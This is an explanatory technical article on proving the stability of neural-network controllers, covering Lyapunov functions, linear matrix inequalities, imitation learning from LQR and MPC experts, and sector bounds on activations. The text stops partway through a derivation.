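# Certifying the Stability of Neural-Network Controllers with Semidefinite Constraints and Imitation Learning

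## What does it mean for a system run by a neural network to be stable?

A neural-network controller is a neural network that takes measurements of a physical system, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and computes the inputs that steer it, such as a motor's torque. Engineers train these controllers by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) or by imitation learning, in which the network copies the recorded decisions of an existing controller or a human operator. Neither method guarantees stability, which for the pendulum means returning upright after a nudge. A stability certificate is a mathematical proof that the system will return to its target state from every starting state in a given region. Since the late 2010s, control theorists have been able to search for such proofs using a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably,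 and to impose the same stability condition on a network during training.

Control theory calls the system under control the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and its input u is whatever the controller can set. The simplest useful model is linear and moves in discrete time steps:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu

Here x⁺ is the state one step later, and A and B are fixed matrices. One test case in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) is a pendulum balanced upright, 0.5 m long with a mass of 0.15 kg, modeled in steps of 0.02 seconds. The state consists of the tilt θ in radians and the angular velocity ω, and the model is θ⁺ = θ + 0.02ω and ω⁺ = 0.392θ + 0.733ω + 0.533u, where u is the torque. With no torque, a small tilt more than triples within a second.

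A state-feedback controller computes the input from the current state, u = π(x). The plant and controller together form the closed loop, x⁺ = Ax + Bπ(x), where each controller output affects the next state the controller receives. An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop leaves unchanged, such as a pendulum standing upright with no torque. By convention, one shifts coordinates so that the equilibrium is at x = 0. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium.

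A plant with a single number for its state shows all of this in miniature:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u

With u = 0, the state grows by 20% a step. The controller u = −0.5x makes the closed loop x⁺ = 0.7x, so a state of 1 goes to 0.7, then 0.49, and is below 0.03 after ten steps. The state shrinks toward zero from any starting point, so the region of attraction is the whole line. This changes if the controller is u = −0.5 tanh(x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that nearly equals x around zero and levels off at ±1. Near zero, the two controllers behave almost identically. Further out, the correction never exceeds 0.5 in size, while the growth of 0.2x per step has no limit. The correction and the growth are equal in size at x ≈ ±2.464. A state between those points returns to zero and a state beyond them grows without bound, so the region of attraction is only the interval between them.

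### Why simulation is not a proof

Monte-Carlo simulation, which runs a controller from many random starting states to see whether the trajectories settle, can be used to investigate stability. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) notes that it gives no formal guarantees. One reason is that each simulation runs for a limited time and can miss later divergence. If the tanh loop starts at x = 2.47, just outside its region of attraction, the state has moved only to about 2.50 after ten steps and appears to be settling, but after forty steps it has passed 8. Simulation also covers only the states someone tried. For a plant with four state variables, a grid with a hundred points along each requires a hundred million runs and still leaves gaps between the points.

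One can use a Lyapunov function to prove stability for every starting state and all future time without computing any trajectories. This is a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium and, everywhere else, is positive and decreases at every step of the closed loop, much as friction reduces the energy of a swinging weight. For x⁺ = 0.7x, one can take V = x². The next value is (0.7x)² = 0.49x², so V falls by 51% at each step from any nonzero x.

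The hard part is finding V, which for a quadratic function means finding its coefficients. For example, the pendulum is stable under the linear controller u = −θ, which applies one newton-metre of torque against each radian of tilt. Holding the pendulum against gravity in this model takes about 0.74 newton-metres per radian. But the sum of squares θ² + ω² doesn't prove stability, because it can increase. From a tilt of 0.1 at rest, the first step leaves the tilt unchanged and adds some velocity, so the sum rises from 0.0100 to 0.0102. The function 40θ² + 2θω + 5ω² does prove it. It falls from 0.4000 to 0.3982 on the same step, and it also falls from every other nonzero state.

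### Matrix inequalities a computer can solve

Functions of this kind have the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. Here P = [40 1; 1 5], with the semicolon separating the rows. A symmetric matrix is positive definite, written P ≻ 0, when xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x, or equivalently when all its eigenvalues are positive. It is negative definite, written P ≺ 0, when xᵀPx < 0 for every nonzero x. A matrix with only positive entries may not be positive definite. For example, [1 2; 2 1] gives −2 when x = (1, −1).

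For a linear controller u = Kx the closed loop is x⁺ = (A + BK)x, and the change in V over one step is

V(x⁺) − V(x) = xᵀ[(A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) − P]x

So V falls at every step exactly when the matrix in brackets is negative definite. This gives the basic test, which Caverly and Forbes (2019), in *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory*, list among the standard results: the closed loop is asymptotically stable if and only if some P ≻ 0 satisfies

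(A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) − P ≺ 0

The "if" half holds because V falls along every trajectory. For the "only if" half, let M = A + BK and suppose that every trajectory decays to zero. Then the infinite sum P = I + MᵀM + (M²)ᵀM² + … converges, and MᵀPM is the same sum without its first term, so MᵀPM − P = −I, which is negative definite. In the one-state example the sum is 1/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96. A stable linear loop therefore has a quadratic Lyapunov function, and failure to find one proves instability. With a neural-network controller, the matrix conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary, so failure to satisfy them no longer proves instability.

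The test is practical because P enters it linearly. With P = [a b; b c], the bracketed matrix for the pendulum has −0.282b + 0.020c in its top left corner, −0.462c + 0.029b + 0.0004a in its bottom right, and 0.020a − 0.269b − 0.103c in both off-diagonal entries. A linear matrix inequality, or LMI, requires a symmetric matrix to be positive or negative definite, where each entry is a linear combination of the unknowns, plus possibly a constant. At a = 40, b = 1, c = 5 the matrix is roughly [−0.183 0.014; 0.014 −2.266], which is negative definite, so the proof for the pendulum is complete.

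The solutions of an LMI form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so a search cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. A semidefinite program, or SDP, minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs, and a solver either returns a solution or reports that none exists, up to numerical tolerance. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, trace the use of LMIs in stability analysis back to about 1890, when Aleksandr Lyapunov stated the continuous-time version of the condition above. Soviet engineers in the 1940s worked out similar conditions by hand, which limited them to systems with two or three states. In 1988, Yurii Nesterov and Arkadii Nemirovskii made large cases routine by developing interior-point methods for problems with LMI constraints. These methods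 approach the optimum from inside the feasible set.

The matrix P also defines an ellipsoid around the equilibrium, the set of states with xᵀPx ≤ 1. If V falls at every step that starts inside the ellipsoid, the state can never leave, because leaving would require V to rise above 1. For the pendulum, the ellipsoid reaches about 0.16 radians of tilt, or 9 degrees. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to (det P)^(−1/2), so a smaller P means a larger ellipsoid.

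With a linear controller, the size of the ellipsoid matters little, because if P passes the test, so does P/100, and the region of attraction is the whole space. Size matters with a neural network because the bounds that replace its nonlinear parts may hold only over a limited range of states. Yin and colleagues prove stability by induction. If the state is inside the ellipsoid, the bounds hold, so V falls and the next state is also inside. The ellipsoid for which this argument holds is the certified region, and it always lies within the region of attraction.

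Nearly every derivation on this subject also uses the Schur complement condition, which states that a block matrix [E F; Fᵀ G] is positive definite exactly when G ≻ 0 and E − FG⁻¹Fᵀ ≻ 0. For the one-state plant in closed loop, x⁺ = 0.7x, the matrix [1 0.7; 0.7 1] is positive definite because 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 > 0, and its eigenvalues are 1.7 and 0.3. Without control, the matrix is [1 1.2; 1.2 1], which is not positive definite because 1 − 1.2² = −0.44, and one of its eigenvalues is −0.2. The closed-loop factor, which contains the controller's gain, is squared in the scalar condition but not in the matrix, so the matrix inequality stays linear when the gain is an unknown.

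### A network that copies an expert

The networks in question here are feedforward: numbers pass through a sequence of layers in one direction, with no memory between time steps. The first layer takes the state, w⁰ = x. Each layer i multiplies what it receives by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a scalar function, the activation, to every entry:

wⁱ = φ(Wⁱwⁱ⁻¹ + bⁱ)

A last matrix and bias turn the final layer's values into the input u. Common activations are tanh and ReLU, which is max(0, v). The controller u = −0.5 tanh(x) is the smallest possible case, with one neuron, an inner weight of 1, an outer weight of −0.5 and no biases. For the pendulum, Yin and colleagues use two layers of ten tanh neurons in their imitation-learning experiments, for a total of 130 weights. They fix all biases at zero, so the network's output at x = 0 is zero, because tanh(0) = 0, and x = 0 remains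 an equilibrium. They concede that this arguably underuses neural networks, but requiring only that the controller π satisfy π(0) = 0 is not a convex constraint on the weights and biases.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. One records pairs of states and inputs (xⱼ, uⱼ) from an expert, which may be a person or a controller that already works, and uses supervised learning to adjust the network's weights to minimise a loss such as the average of ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖². This needs no reward function and doesn't require running a half-trained controller on the plant to gather data. However, the loss measures the error at each recorded state separately and doesn't account for where the controller's inputs take the plant afterwards.

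Two kinds of controller usually serve as the expert. The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, minimises a weighted sum of squared states and squared inputs over all future steps. For a linear plant without limits on the input, the optimal controller is a fixed gain, u = Kx. The controller u = −0.5x in the one-state example is the LQR solution when each step costs x² + 8.75u². Its total future cost from x is 6.25x². This total is a Lyapunov function because it falls at every step by the cost of that step, so an LQR expert comes with a proof of its stability.

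Unlike LQR, model predictive control (MPC) accounts for hard limits on inputs and states. At every time step it plans a short sequence of inputs that minimises a cost function within those limits, applies only the first input, and plans again from the new state. The expert in the vehicle-steering experiment of Yin and colleagues plans five steps ahead and keeps the front-wheel angle within ±30 degrees. They use explicit MPC, which solves the planning problem in advance for all states and stores the solution as a set of simple formulas, each covering one region of states. At run time, the controller only has to find the formula that applies to the current state and evaluate it.

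The usual reason for copying MPC with a network is speed. MPC has to solve an optimisation problem or search a table at each step, while a small network needs only a few multiplications and evaluations of tanh. A network can only be slower than an LQR controller, which is already a single matrix multiplication. In the steering experiment, 500 simulated time steps took 0.38 seconds on a laptop with the explicit MPC law and 0.011 to 0.012 seconds with the networks, which were more than thirty times faster. Either would have kept up on that laptop, since even the MPC law took less than a millisecond per step and each time step was 20 milliseconds. The speed-up matters more on a cheap embedded processor, or with a longer planning horizon and more states, where the number of patches in an explicit MPC law can grow very quickly.

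## Why is a close copy of a stable expert not always stable?

Suppose the expert for the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u applies u = −0.25x. The closed loop is x⁺ = 0.95x, so the state shrinks by 5% a step. A copy trained on recordings of this expert might learn u = −0.19x, which is off by only 0.06 per unit of state. Its closed loop is x⁺ = 1.01x, so the state grows by 1% a step. After 100 steps from x = 1, the state is about 0.006 under the expert and 2.7 under the copy.

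The difference hardly shows in the training loss. Along the expert's trajectory from x = 1, the copy's squared errors are 0.0036x². Because the state keeps shrinking, they total at most 0.037 however long the recording, and the average over 100 steps is below 0.0004. A copy with the opposite error, u = −0.31x, has exactly the same loss but is more stable than the expert, with a factor of 0.89. The closed loop is stable only if the gain lies between −2.2 and −0.2, and the expert's gain is only 0.05 from the upper limit. If the expert were u = −0.5x, a copy would be stable with any gain error smaller than 0.3.

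### How errors compound

This copy makes the same proportional error everywhere. A copy can also be accurate in states the expert visited and badly wrong elsewhere. Each error shifts the next state, so the copy drifts to states absent from the recordings, where its errors may be larger and shift the state further. This effect, called compounding error, makes the copy stray much further from the expert than its errors on the expert's states would suggest.

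Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, construct an extreme case. Two coordinates of the plant's state double at every step without control, and the expert cancels both immediately. Each of m demonstrations starts with a unit displacement, along the second coordinate with probability 1/m and along the first otherwise. With 100 demonstrations, there is a 37% chance that all of them start along the first. A copy that corrects the first coordinate and ignores the second then has zero training loss. If it starts from a displacement along the second coordinate, the state doubles at every step. Such a start has only a 1% chance, but the expected total error over 20 steps is still more than 40,000.

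For linear plants, a copy can fail in this way only if the data leave out some direction or the error is too large for the expert's margin. Xia, Li and Mou (2026) prove this in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, in continuous time and for controllers that are linear plus a constant. If the expert passes the Lyapunov test and its recorded states vary in every direction, any such copy with a loss below a certain threshold is also stable. The threshold doesn't shrink as the recordings get longer, but it does depend on the expert, as the two gains −0.25 and −0.5 illustrate.

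The guarantee fails for the main system that Xia and colleagues study, a model of the plasma in a fusion reactor. The state of a plasma is a distribution of particle positions and velocities, which no finite list of numbers can fully describe. They construct a copy whose loss can be made arbitrarily small, but which makes a small constant error in a wave pattern that the expert's trajectories never excite. That pattern is unstable, and its electric field grows by about 29% per unit of time until it is no longer small.

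### Stable plants that a copy destabilises

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that compounding error can be harmful even if the plant settles down without any control. They assume that the plant is strongly stable both alone (open loop) and under the expert's control (closed loop), meaning that if two runs differ in their starting states or inputs, the effect of each difference dies out exponentially. The plant and expert are also smooth and deterministic. The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each, doesn't know the plant's equations, and can neither experiment on the plant nor consult the expert again.

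Under these assumptions they construct a family of problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to a constant times ε, where ε shrinks as a power of n. But if a training method always returns a smooth policy without memory, whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on the state, then for some problem in the family the policy's error in operation is at least a constant times 1.05^H · ε, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result depends only on the kind of policy returned, so it covers offline reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning.

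The core of the proof is a pair of two-state plants, x⁺ = A₁x + u and x⁺ = A₂x + u, each with its own linear expert. The construction has one free parameter, and setting it to 0.4 gives

A₁ = [1.4 0.6; −0.6 0.2], K₁ = [−1.4 −0.6; 0.6 0]

A₂ = [−0.9 0.6; 0 0.2], K₂ = [0.9 −0.6; 0 0]

Both plants are stable without control, since A₁ has the eigenvalue 0.8 twice and A₂ has the eigenvalues −0.9 and 0.2. Both closed-loop matrices are [0 0; 0 0.2]. If every demonstration starts with the first state at zero, both experts apply u = (−0.6x₂, 0) and the second state shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step. The recordings from the two plants are then identical.

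A linear copy that reproduces these recordings must have (−0.6, 0) as the second column of its gain, but the data don't determine the first column. If its top entry is a, each step multiplies a small displacement of the first state by 1.4 + a in the first plant and by −0.9 + a in the second. The first plant is stable only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and the second only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilizes both. Even with the best compromise, a = −0.25, the displacement grows by 15% a step in either plant. Both plants would be stable with no control, but that would not imitate the expert.

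A learner could copy purely linear experts exactly from noiseless data. The full construction therefore adds a region of states where the expert has to cancel a nonlinear function that no learner can reconstruct perfectly from n samples. The copy's small error there displaces the first state, and the feedback then amplifies the displacement.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a four-state version of this problem with 8,192 demonstrations. As training continued, the networks' error on held-out expert data fell, but their error when they controlled the plant rose. Over runs of up to 32 steps, random inputs did better than every learned policy, because the plant's own stability keeps the effect of random inputs from building up.

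The problem is worse for plants that are unstable on their own. Their error in operation can grow as 2^H · ε until it reaches a constant, and no choice of policy avoids this, even one with memory or elaborate randomness. This result requires a state with enough dimensions, at least 43 for a horizon of 100 steps. For a one-state plant such as x⁺ = ±1.2x + u with unknown sign, a policy with memory can infer the sign from the state's response to one input and then cancel the growth.

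These lower bounds all assume that the learner does not know the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner that knew the equations could consider only policies that stabilise the plant, and its errors would no longer compound. In the two-plant example, the learner can choose a once it knows which plant is real. A semidefinite constraint uses this knowledge, in the form of the matrices A and B.

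### What helps when the plant is unknown

Without a model, one can change the data or the form of the policy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning with a smooth policy works, even if the plant is unstable on its own, provided the expert's states after the first step are spread widely enough. Once the training error is below a threshold, the error when the policy runs grows only in proportion to the horizon, apart from a term for states that the data cover thinly.

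In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show how to collect suitable data. While the expert runs the plant, they add a small random disturbance to each input but record the input the expert intended. The disturbances push the state in the same directions as a copy's errors would, so the recordings include the expert's recoveries. If half the demonstrations are disturbed and half are clean, the squared distance between the copy's and the expert's trajectories is at most proportional to the horizon times the squared training error, divided by the square of the disturbance size. The proof requires a smooth plant, a smooth policy, a stable closed loop with the expert and a small enough disturbance, but the plant needn't be stable on its own.

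The undisturbed half of the demonstrations matters because the disturbed ones drift away from the expert's normal path. If all the demonstrations are disturbed, some error can remain however many one collects. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, collecting this mix of demonstrations once worked about as well as DAgger, a method that repeatedly runs the half-trained copy and asks the expert what it would have done in the states the copy reached. When the disturbance was large, recording the disturbed inputs instead of the inputs the expert intended gave very poor results.

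The other remedy is action chunking. The policy observes the state once, predicts the next several inputs and applies all of them before observing the state again. If the plant is stable on its own, deviations shrink during each chunk instead of feeding back through the imperfect copy at every step. Zhang and colleagues prove that the trajectory error is then at most a constant times the training error, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. The chunk must be longer than a minimum that grows only logarithmically with the plant's stability constants and the policy's sensitivity to the state. The copy must also be stable when run on some, possibly inaccurate, model of the plant. Predicting a long chunk and applying only its first input doesn't help.

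Executing slightly longer action chunks drastically raised the success rate in a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, but chunking was disastrous in HalfCheetah, which is unstable without feedback. The one-state plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u shows why, since an error in its state grows 4.3-fold during a chunk of eight steps. Rounding the inputs to a finite set of values also requires a stable plant, because deviations can otherwise accumulate without bound, according to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026).

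Robot arms often meet the condition because a fast low-level controller tracks the positions that the policy commands. The controller's gains also affect how errors compound. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) bounds the probability of failure by the validation loss times an amplification factor that depends on these gains. The bound is tightest for soft, heavily damped gains and loosest for stiff, lightly damped ones, so relying on validation loss alone can lead to the wrong choice of gains.

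### Making stability part of the training problem

Tu and colleagues build a stability requirement into training. Their method, CMILe (Constrained Mixing Iterative Learning), starts with the expert running the plant. Each round trains a policy π̂ₖ to match the expert's actions at the states just visited, then mixes it into the policy running the plant, πₖ, to get πₖ₊₁ = (1 − α)πₖ + απ̂ₖ. Each new policy has to stay close to the previous one and keep the closed loop incrementally stable, meaning that trajectories from different starting points converge. The number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the horizon if the trajectories converge exponentially, but it does if they converge more slowly.

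For a neural network, however, the stability constraint must hold at every state in a region, and Tu and colleagues left it out of their main implementation. In a linear test with 10 states and 4 inputs, they had a Lyapunov function to enforce the constraint, but it made only a small difference, and only when the expert was nearly unstable and data were scarce. Adding the constraint as a penalty to behaviour cloning does not prove the copy stable, but on a nonlinear plant it cut the median final distance from the expert from 0.335 to 0.149 when the expert was strongly stable, and from 2.067 to 1.899 when it was weakly stable.

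### A matrix inequality for linear copies

If the plant is linear and known, and the copy is a linear controller u = Kx, one can exclude unstable copies. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (Havens and Hu, 2021) minimises the behaviour-cloning loss plus a penalty on the size of K, and allows only gains for which every eigenvalue of A + BK has magnitude below 1.

The set of such gains isn't convex. With A = 0 and B = I, for example, the gains [0 4; 0 0] and [0 0; 4 0] both bring every state to zero within two steps, but under their average, [0 2; 2 0], the state (1, 1) doubles at every step. The Lyapunov test doesn't solve the problem directly, because (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) − P ≺ 0 contains products of the unknowns P and K. A standard change of variables removes them. Let Q = P⁻¹ and L = KQ. Reversing the sign of the inequality and multiplying it by Q on both sides gives

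Q − (AQ + BL)ᵀQ⁻¹(AQ + BL) ≻ 0

and by the Schur complement condition this is equivalent, for Q ≻ 0, to

[Q (AQ + BL)ᵀ; AQ + BL Q] ≻ 0

Every entry is now linear in Q and L, so this is an LMI. Each step is an equivalence, and because Q is invertible, we can recover P = Q⁻¹ and K = LQ⁻¹ from any solution. The solutions of the LMI therefore give exactly the stabilising gains. For the one-state plant the condition is |1.2q + l| < q, which puts the gain l/q between −2.2 and −0.2, as before.

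The difficulty is now in the loss, which contains LQ⁻¹xⱼ for each recorded state xⱼ and isn't convex in Q and L. One of the two methods Havens and Hu use is projected gradient descent, which starts from any solution of the LMI and takes a gradient step on the loss. The result may violate the LMI, so the method then solves a semidefinite program to find the nearest pair (Q, L) that satisfies it, and repeats. Every projected pair gives a stabilising gain, so one can stop after any projection.

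The alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM, keeps K as a separate unknown and treats L = KQ as a constraint to reach gradually. It adds to the loss the terms tr(Yᵀ(KQ − L)) + (ρ/2)‖KQ − L‖², where ρ is a fixed penalty weight and Y is a matrix of running corrections. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Minimise over K with Q and L fixed. This is a convex problem without the LMI.
2. Minimise over Q and L with K fixed, subject to the LMI. This is a semidefinite program.
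3. Add ρ(KQ − L) to Y, which raises the price of any remaining disagreement.

K and LQ⁻¹ match only once the method has converged. If it stops early, LQ⁻¹ is the safer gain because it satisfies the LMI after the second step of each iteration. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best gain. Yin and colleagues use the same change of variables and ADMM for the weights of a neural network.

Stability alone can be a weak requirement. If an unconstrained fit gives a gain of −0.19 for the one-state plant, the constrained fit may return one just inside the stable range, such as −0.201. The state then takes about 700 steps to halve, compared with 14 under the expert. Replacing the upper-left Q in the LMI with r²Q enforces faster decay by keeping all closed-loop eigenvalues below r in magnitude.

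### Adding robustness

Havens and Hu also consider an expert known to tolerate errors in the model. They write the plant as x⁺ = Ax + Bu + B₁v, where v = Δ(z) is the effect of whatever the model leaves out. Here z = C₁x + D₁₂u, and Δ is an unknown map. The H∞ norm of the closed loop is the largest possible ratio of the size of z to the size of v, where a signal's size is the square root of its summed squares over time. By the small-gain theorem, if this norm is below γ, the loop is stable for every causal Δ whose output has at most 1/γ times the size of its input.

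For the one-state plant, suppose the coefficient is really 1.2 + δ, so that v = δx and z = x. If the closed-loop factor is m, the norm is 1/(1 − |m|). For the expert u = −0.25x it is 20, so the expert tolerates any δ smaller than 0.05 in size. For u = −0.5x it is about 3.3, and the tolerance is 0.3. In the variables Q and L, the bound on the norm is again an LMI:

[Q AQ+BL B₁ 0; ∗ Q 0 (C₁Q+D₁₂L)ᵀ; ∗ ∗ I 0; ∗ ∗ ∗ γ²I] ≻ 0

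Each ∗ stands for the transpose of the block opposite it. As γ grows, the condition loosens and approaches the plain stability LMI. If γ is too small, the condition can exclude the expert itself. In the one-state example, requiring a norm below 4 would restrict the gain to between −1.95 and −0.45, which rules out the expert's gain of −0.25.

### Three kinds of expert

Havens and Hu compared their methods with plain fitting and with an earlier constraint. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) requires the copy to be the optimal LQR gain for some choice of cost. For some state-cost matrix S and input-cost matrix R, the gain K must satisfy P = S + AᵀP(A + BK) and RK + BᵀP(A + BK) = 0. Palan and colleagues tested this on random four-state plants and on a linear model of a Boeing 747 in level flight. With few demonstrations,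 plain fitting sometimes returned gains with infinite long-run cost, but the constrained fit never did.

The Kalman constraint is stronger than stability. For the one-state plant, the first equation gives S = P(1 − 1.2m). Since S can't be negative and P > 0, the closed-loop factor m can be at most 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The expert u = −0.25x has a factor of 0.95, so it isn't optimal for any quadratic cost. The constraint would push a copy of it to a gain of −0.37 or lower, making the closed loop more stable but the imitation less accurate.

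Havens and Hu's experiments show the same trade-off. In each, they drew 10 random plants with four states and two inputs and added noise to the expert's demonstrations. The first kind of expert was aggressive, with a gain near the edge of the stabilising set. With 5 to 50 demonstrations, plain fitting often gave unstable closed loops, while projected gradient descent and ADMM, which enforced a stability constraint, always gave stable ones. Havens and Hu measured each copy's squared distance from the expert's trajectories over 100 steps, but averaged only the stable runs for plain fitting, which makes it look better than it was. The Kalman constraint also kept every copy stable, but those copies stayed much further from the expert's trajectories than the stability-constrained ones did, and more data didn't close the gap.

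The second kind of expert was LQR-optimal. The Kalman constraint did best with 2 to 20 demonstrations because it assumes such an expert. ADMM with only the stability LMI approached its performance as data accumulated. Projected gradient descent was better than ADMM with little data and slightly worse with more. Plain fitting failed less often than it did with the aggressive experts, because LQR gains are well inside the stabilising set.

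The third kind of expert minimised the H∞ norm. Havens and Hu set γ to the expert's norm plus 0.1, which assumes substantial prior knowledge, and the copies trained with the robustness LMI stayed under that limit in every trial. Plain fitting still produced some unstable loops. The stability LMI and the Kalman constraint always stabilised the plant but started with much larger norms. With few demonstrations, the Kalman constraint did better than the stability LMI because LQR gains have some inherent robustness.

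## How does stability with a neural network in the loop become a matrix inequality?

The Lyapunov test for a linear controller uses a single matrix, A + BK. A network controller has no such matrix, because the slope of a tanh or ReLU neuron changes with its input. But each neuron is a known scalar function, and the network's other operations are multiplications by weights, so the closed loop can be treated as a linear system connected to a set of scalar functions. Yin and colleagues replace each function with an inequality it satisfies, then search for a quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases for every neuron output the inequalities allow.

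Control theorists have studied such loops since the 1940s, when the Soviet scientist Anatoly Lur'e considered a linear system with one nonlinear element in its feedback path and assumed only that the element's graph lay between two straight lines. In 1949 Mark Aizerman conjectured that the loop is stable if it is stable with every straight line between those two in place of the element, but counterexamples later disproved this. The circle criterion of the 1960s is a correct test for a single nonlinear element. It represents the two lines by a disc in the complex plane. If the plant is stable without control, the criterion guarantees stability when the plot of the plant's frequency response stays out of the disc.

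A network has dozens of nonlinear elements or more, so the analysis needs a semidefinite program instead of a plot. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) sets one up for a network without a plant, to prove, for example, that an image classifier keeps its label when each pixel changes slightly. The paper replaces the activation functions with quadratic inequalities between each neuron's input and output. The real network satisfies these inequalities, so anything that holds for all outputs satisfying them also holds for the network. Yin and colleagues apply the same idea to a network connected to a plant.

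### Separating the activations from the weights

Let v be the list of inputs to all the activations, from every layer, and w the list of their outputs. For a network with two hidden layers and no biases,

u = W³w², v¹ = W¹x, v² = W²w¹

These equations are linear, and one can collect them into a single matrix N:

[u; v] = N[x; w], with w = φ(v)

For two layers, N = [0, 0, W³; W¹, 0, 0; 0, W², 0], where the rows give u, v¹ and v² and the columns multiply x, w¹ and w². N contains all the weights, and φ applies the activation to each entry of v. The proof uses four blocks of N. N_ux and N_uw produce u from x and w, and N_vx and N_vw produce v from x and w. In an ordinary feedforward network N_ux is zero, because the state reaches the output only through the neurons. This section uses the controller u = −0.8 tanh(x) as its example throughout. For this controller, v = x and u = −0.8w, so N = [0,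 −0.8; 1, 0].

If the network has biases, N gains a column. Yin and colleagues then measure each quantity as its difference from its equilibrium value, which cancels the biases.

The same form also covers networks whose neurons feed each other in loops. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) allows such loops by letting N_vw be a full matrix. The outputs w are then the solution of an equation instead of the result of one pass through the layers. For activations such as tanh and ReLU, whose slope never exceeds 1, the equation has exactly one solution if the matrix of absolute values of N_vw has all its eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude. Feedforward networks always meet this condition because those eigenvalues are all zero.

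### Bounding each activation between two lines

An activation φ lies in the sector [α, β] if

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0

for every v. For positive v this says that φ(v) is between αv and βv, and for negative v the order reverses. Both tanh and ReLU lie in the sector [0, 1]. That is a loose description: it allows a neuron with input 2 to output anything from 0 to 2, while tanh(2) is 0.964.

A local sector needs to hold only on an interval. The ratio tanh(v)/v approaches 1 at zero and falls as v moves away from zero, so on the interval from −v̄ to v̄ it is smallest at the ends, and tanh lies in the sector [tanh(v̄)/v̄, 1]. The lower slope is 0.997 at v̄ = 0.1, 0.895 at v̄ = 0.6, and 0.5 at v̄ ≈ 1.915. Yin and colleagues confined the first-layer inputs to ±0.1 for a pendulum and mostly to ±0.6 for a vehicle, so the first-layer neurons were close to linear in both analyses.

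If a neuron's input at the equilibrium is a nonzero v*, the two lines pass through (v*, φ(v*)) instead of the origin, and their slopes are those of the flattest and steepest chords from that point.

Writing w for φ(v), doubling the inequality and multiplying it out gives a quadratic constraint:

−2αβv² + 2(α + β)vw − 2w² ≥ 0

The left side is [v; w]ᵀ[−2αβ, α + β; α + β, −2][v; w], a quadratic form like the one in a Lyapunov function, so the two can be added.

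### How far each neuron's input can range

The local sectors depend on an interval for the input to every neuron. We choose the intervals for the first layer and compute the rest by interval bound propagation. If the first-layer inputs lie within ±v̄¹, their tanh outputs lie within ±tanh(v̄¹), because tanh is increasing. Each input to the second layer is a weighted sum of those outputs, so its largest possible absolute value is the sum of each absolute weight times the corresponding output bound. The same calculation gives the intervals for each later layer. With biases or asymmetric intervals, an input with weights y and bias b lies within yᵀc + b ± Σ|yⱼrⱼ|, where c holds the midpoints of the incoming intervals and r their half-widths.

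Suppose two first-layer neurons have inputs within ±1.915, so their outputs stay within ±0.9575, and a second-layer neuron weights those outputs by 0.6 and −0.8. The second-layer neuron's input is then at most 1.4 × 0.9575 ≈ 1.34 in magnitude, and its lower slope is 0.65.

This takes about as much computation as running the network once, but it treats the outputs of a layer as if they could take their extreme values independently. If both first-layer neurons in the example had x itself as their input, the second-layer input would be −0.2 tanh(x), which never exceeds 0.2 in size, and the neuron's true lower slope would be 0.987. In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) call the exact ranges computationally prohibitive and propagate linear upper and lower bounds for each neuron instead of constant ones.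 *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) still uses constant bounds, taking both the propagation and the local sectors from Yin and colleagues, for networks that control a heat-like process from its edge.

### Adding the constraints to the Lyapunov condition

For V(x) = xᵀPx, the change over one step is a quadratic form in x and u:

V(x⁺) − V(x) = [x; u]ᵀ[AᵀPA − P, AᵀPB; BᵀPA, BᵀPB][x; u]

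This matrix is never negative definite because BᵀPB can't be negative. If u could take any value, a large enough input would always raise V. In the example with P = 1, substituting u = −0.8w gives 0.44x² − 1.92xw + 0.64w². At x = 1 and w = 0, this expression equals 0.44, so V would rise. But a tanh neuron with input x = 1 outputs w = 0.762, which makes the expression −0.651, so V falls.

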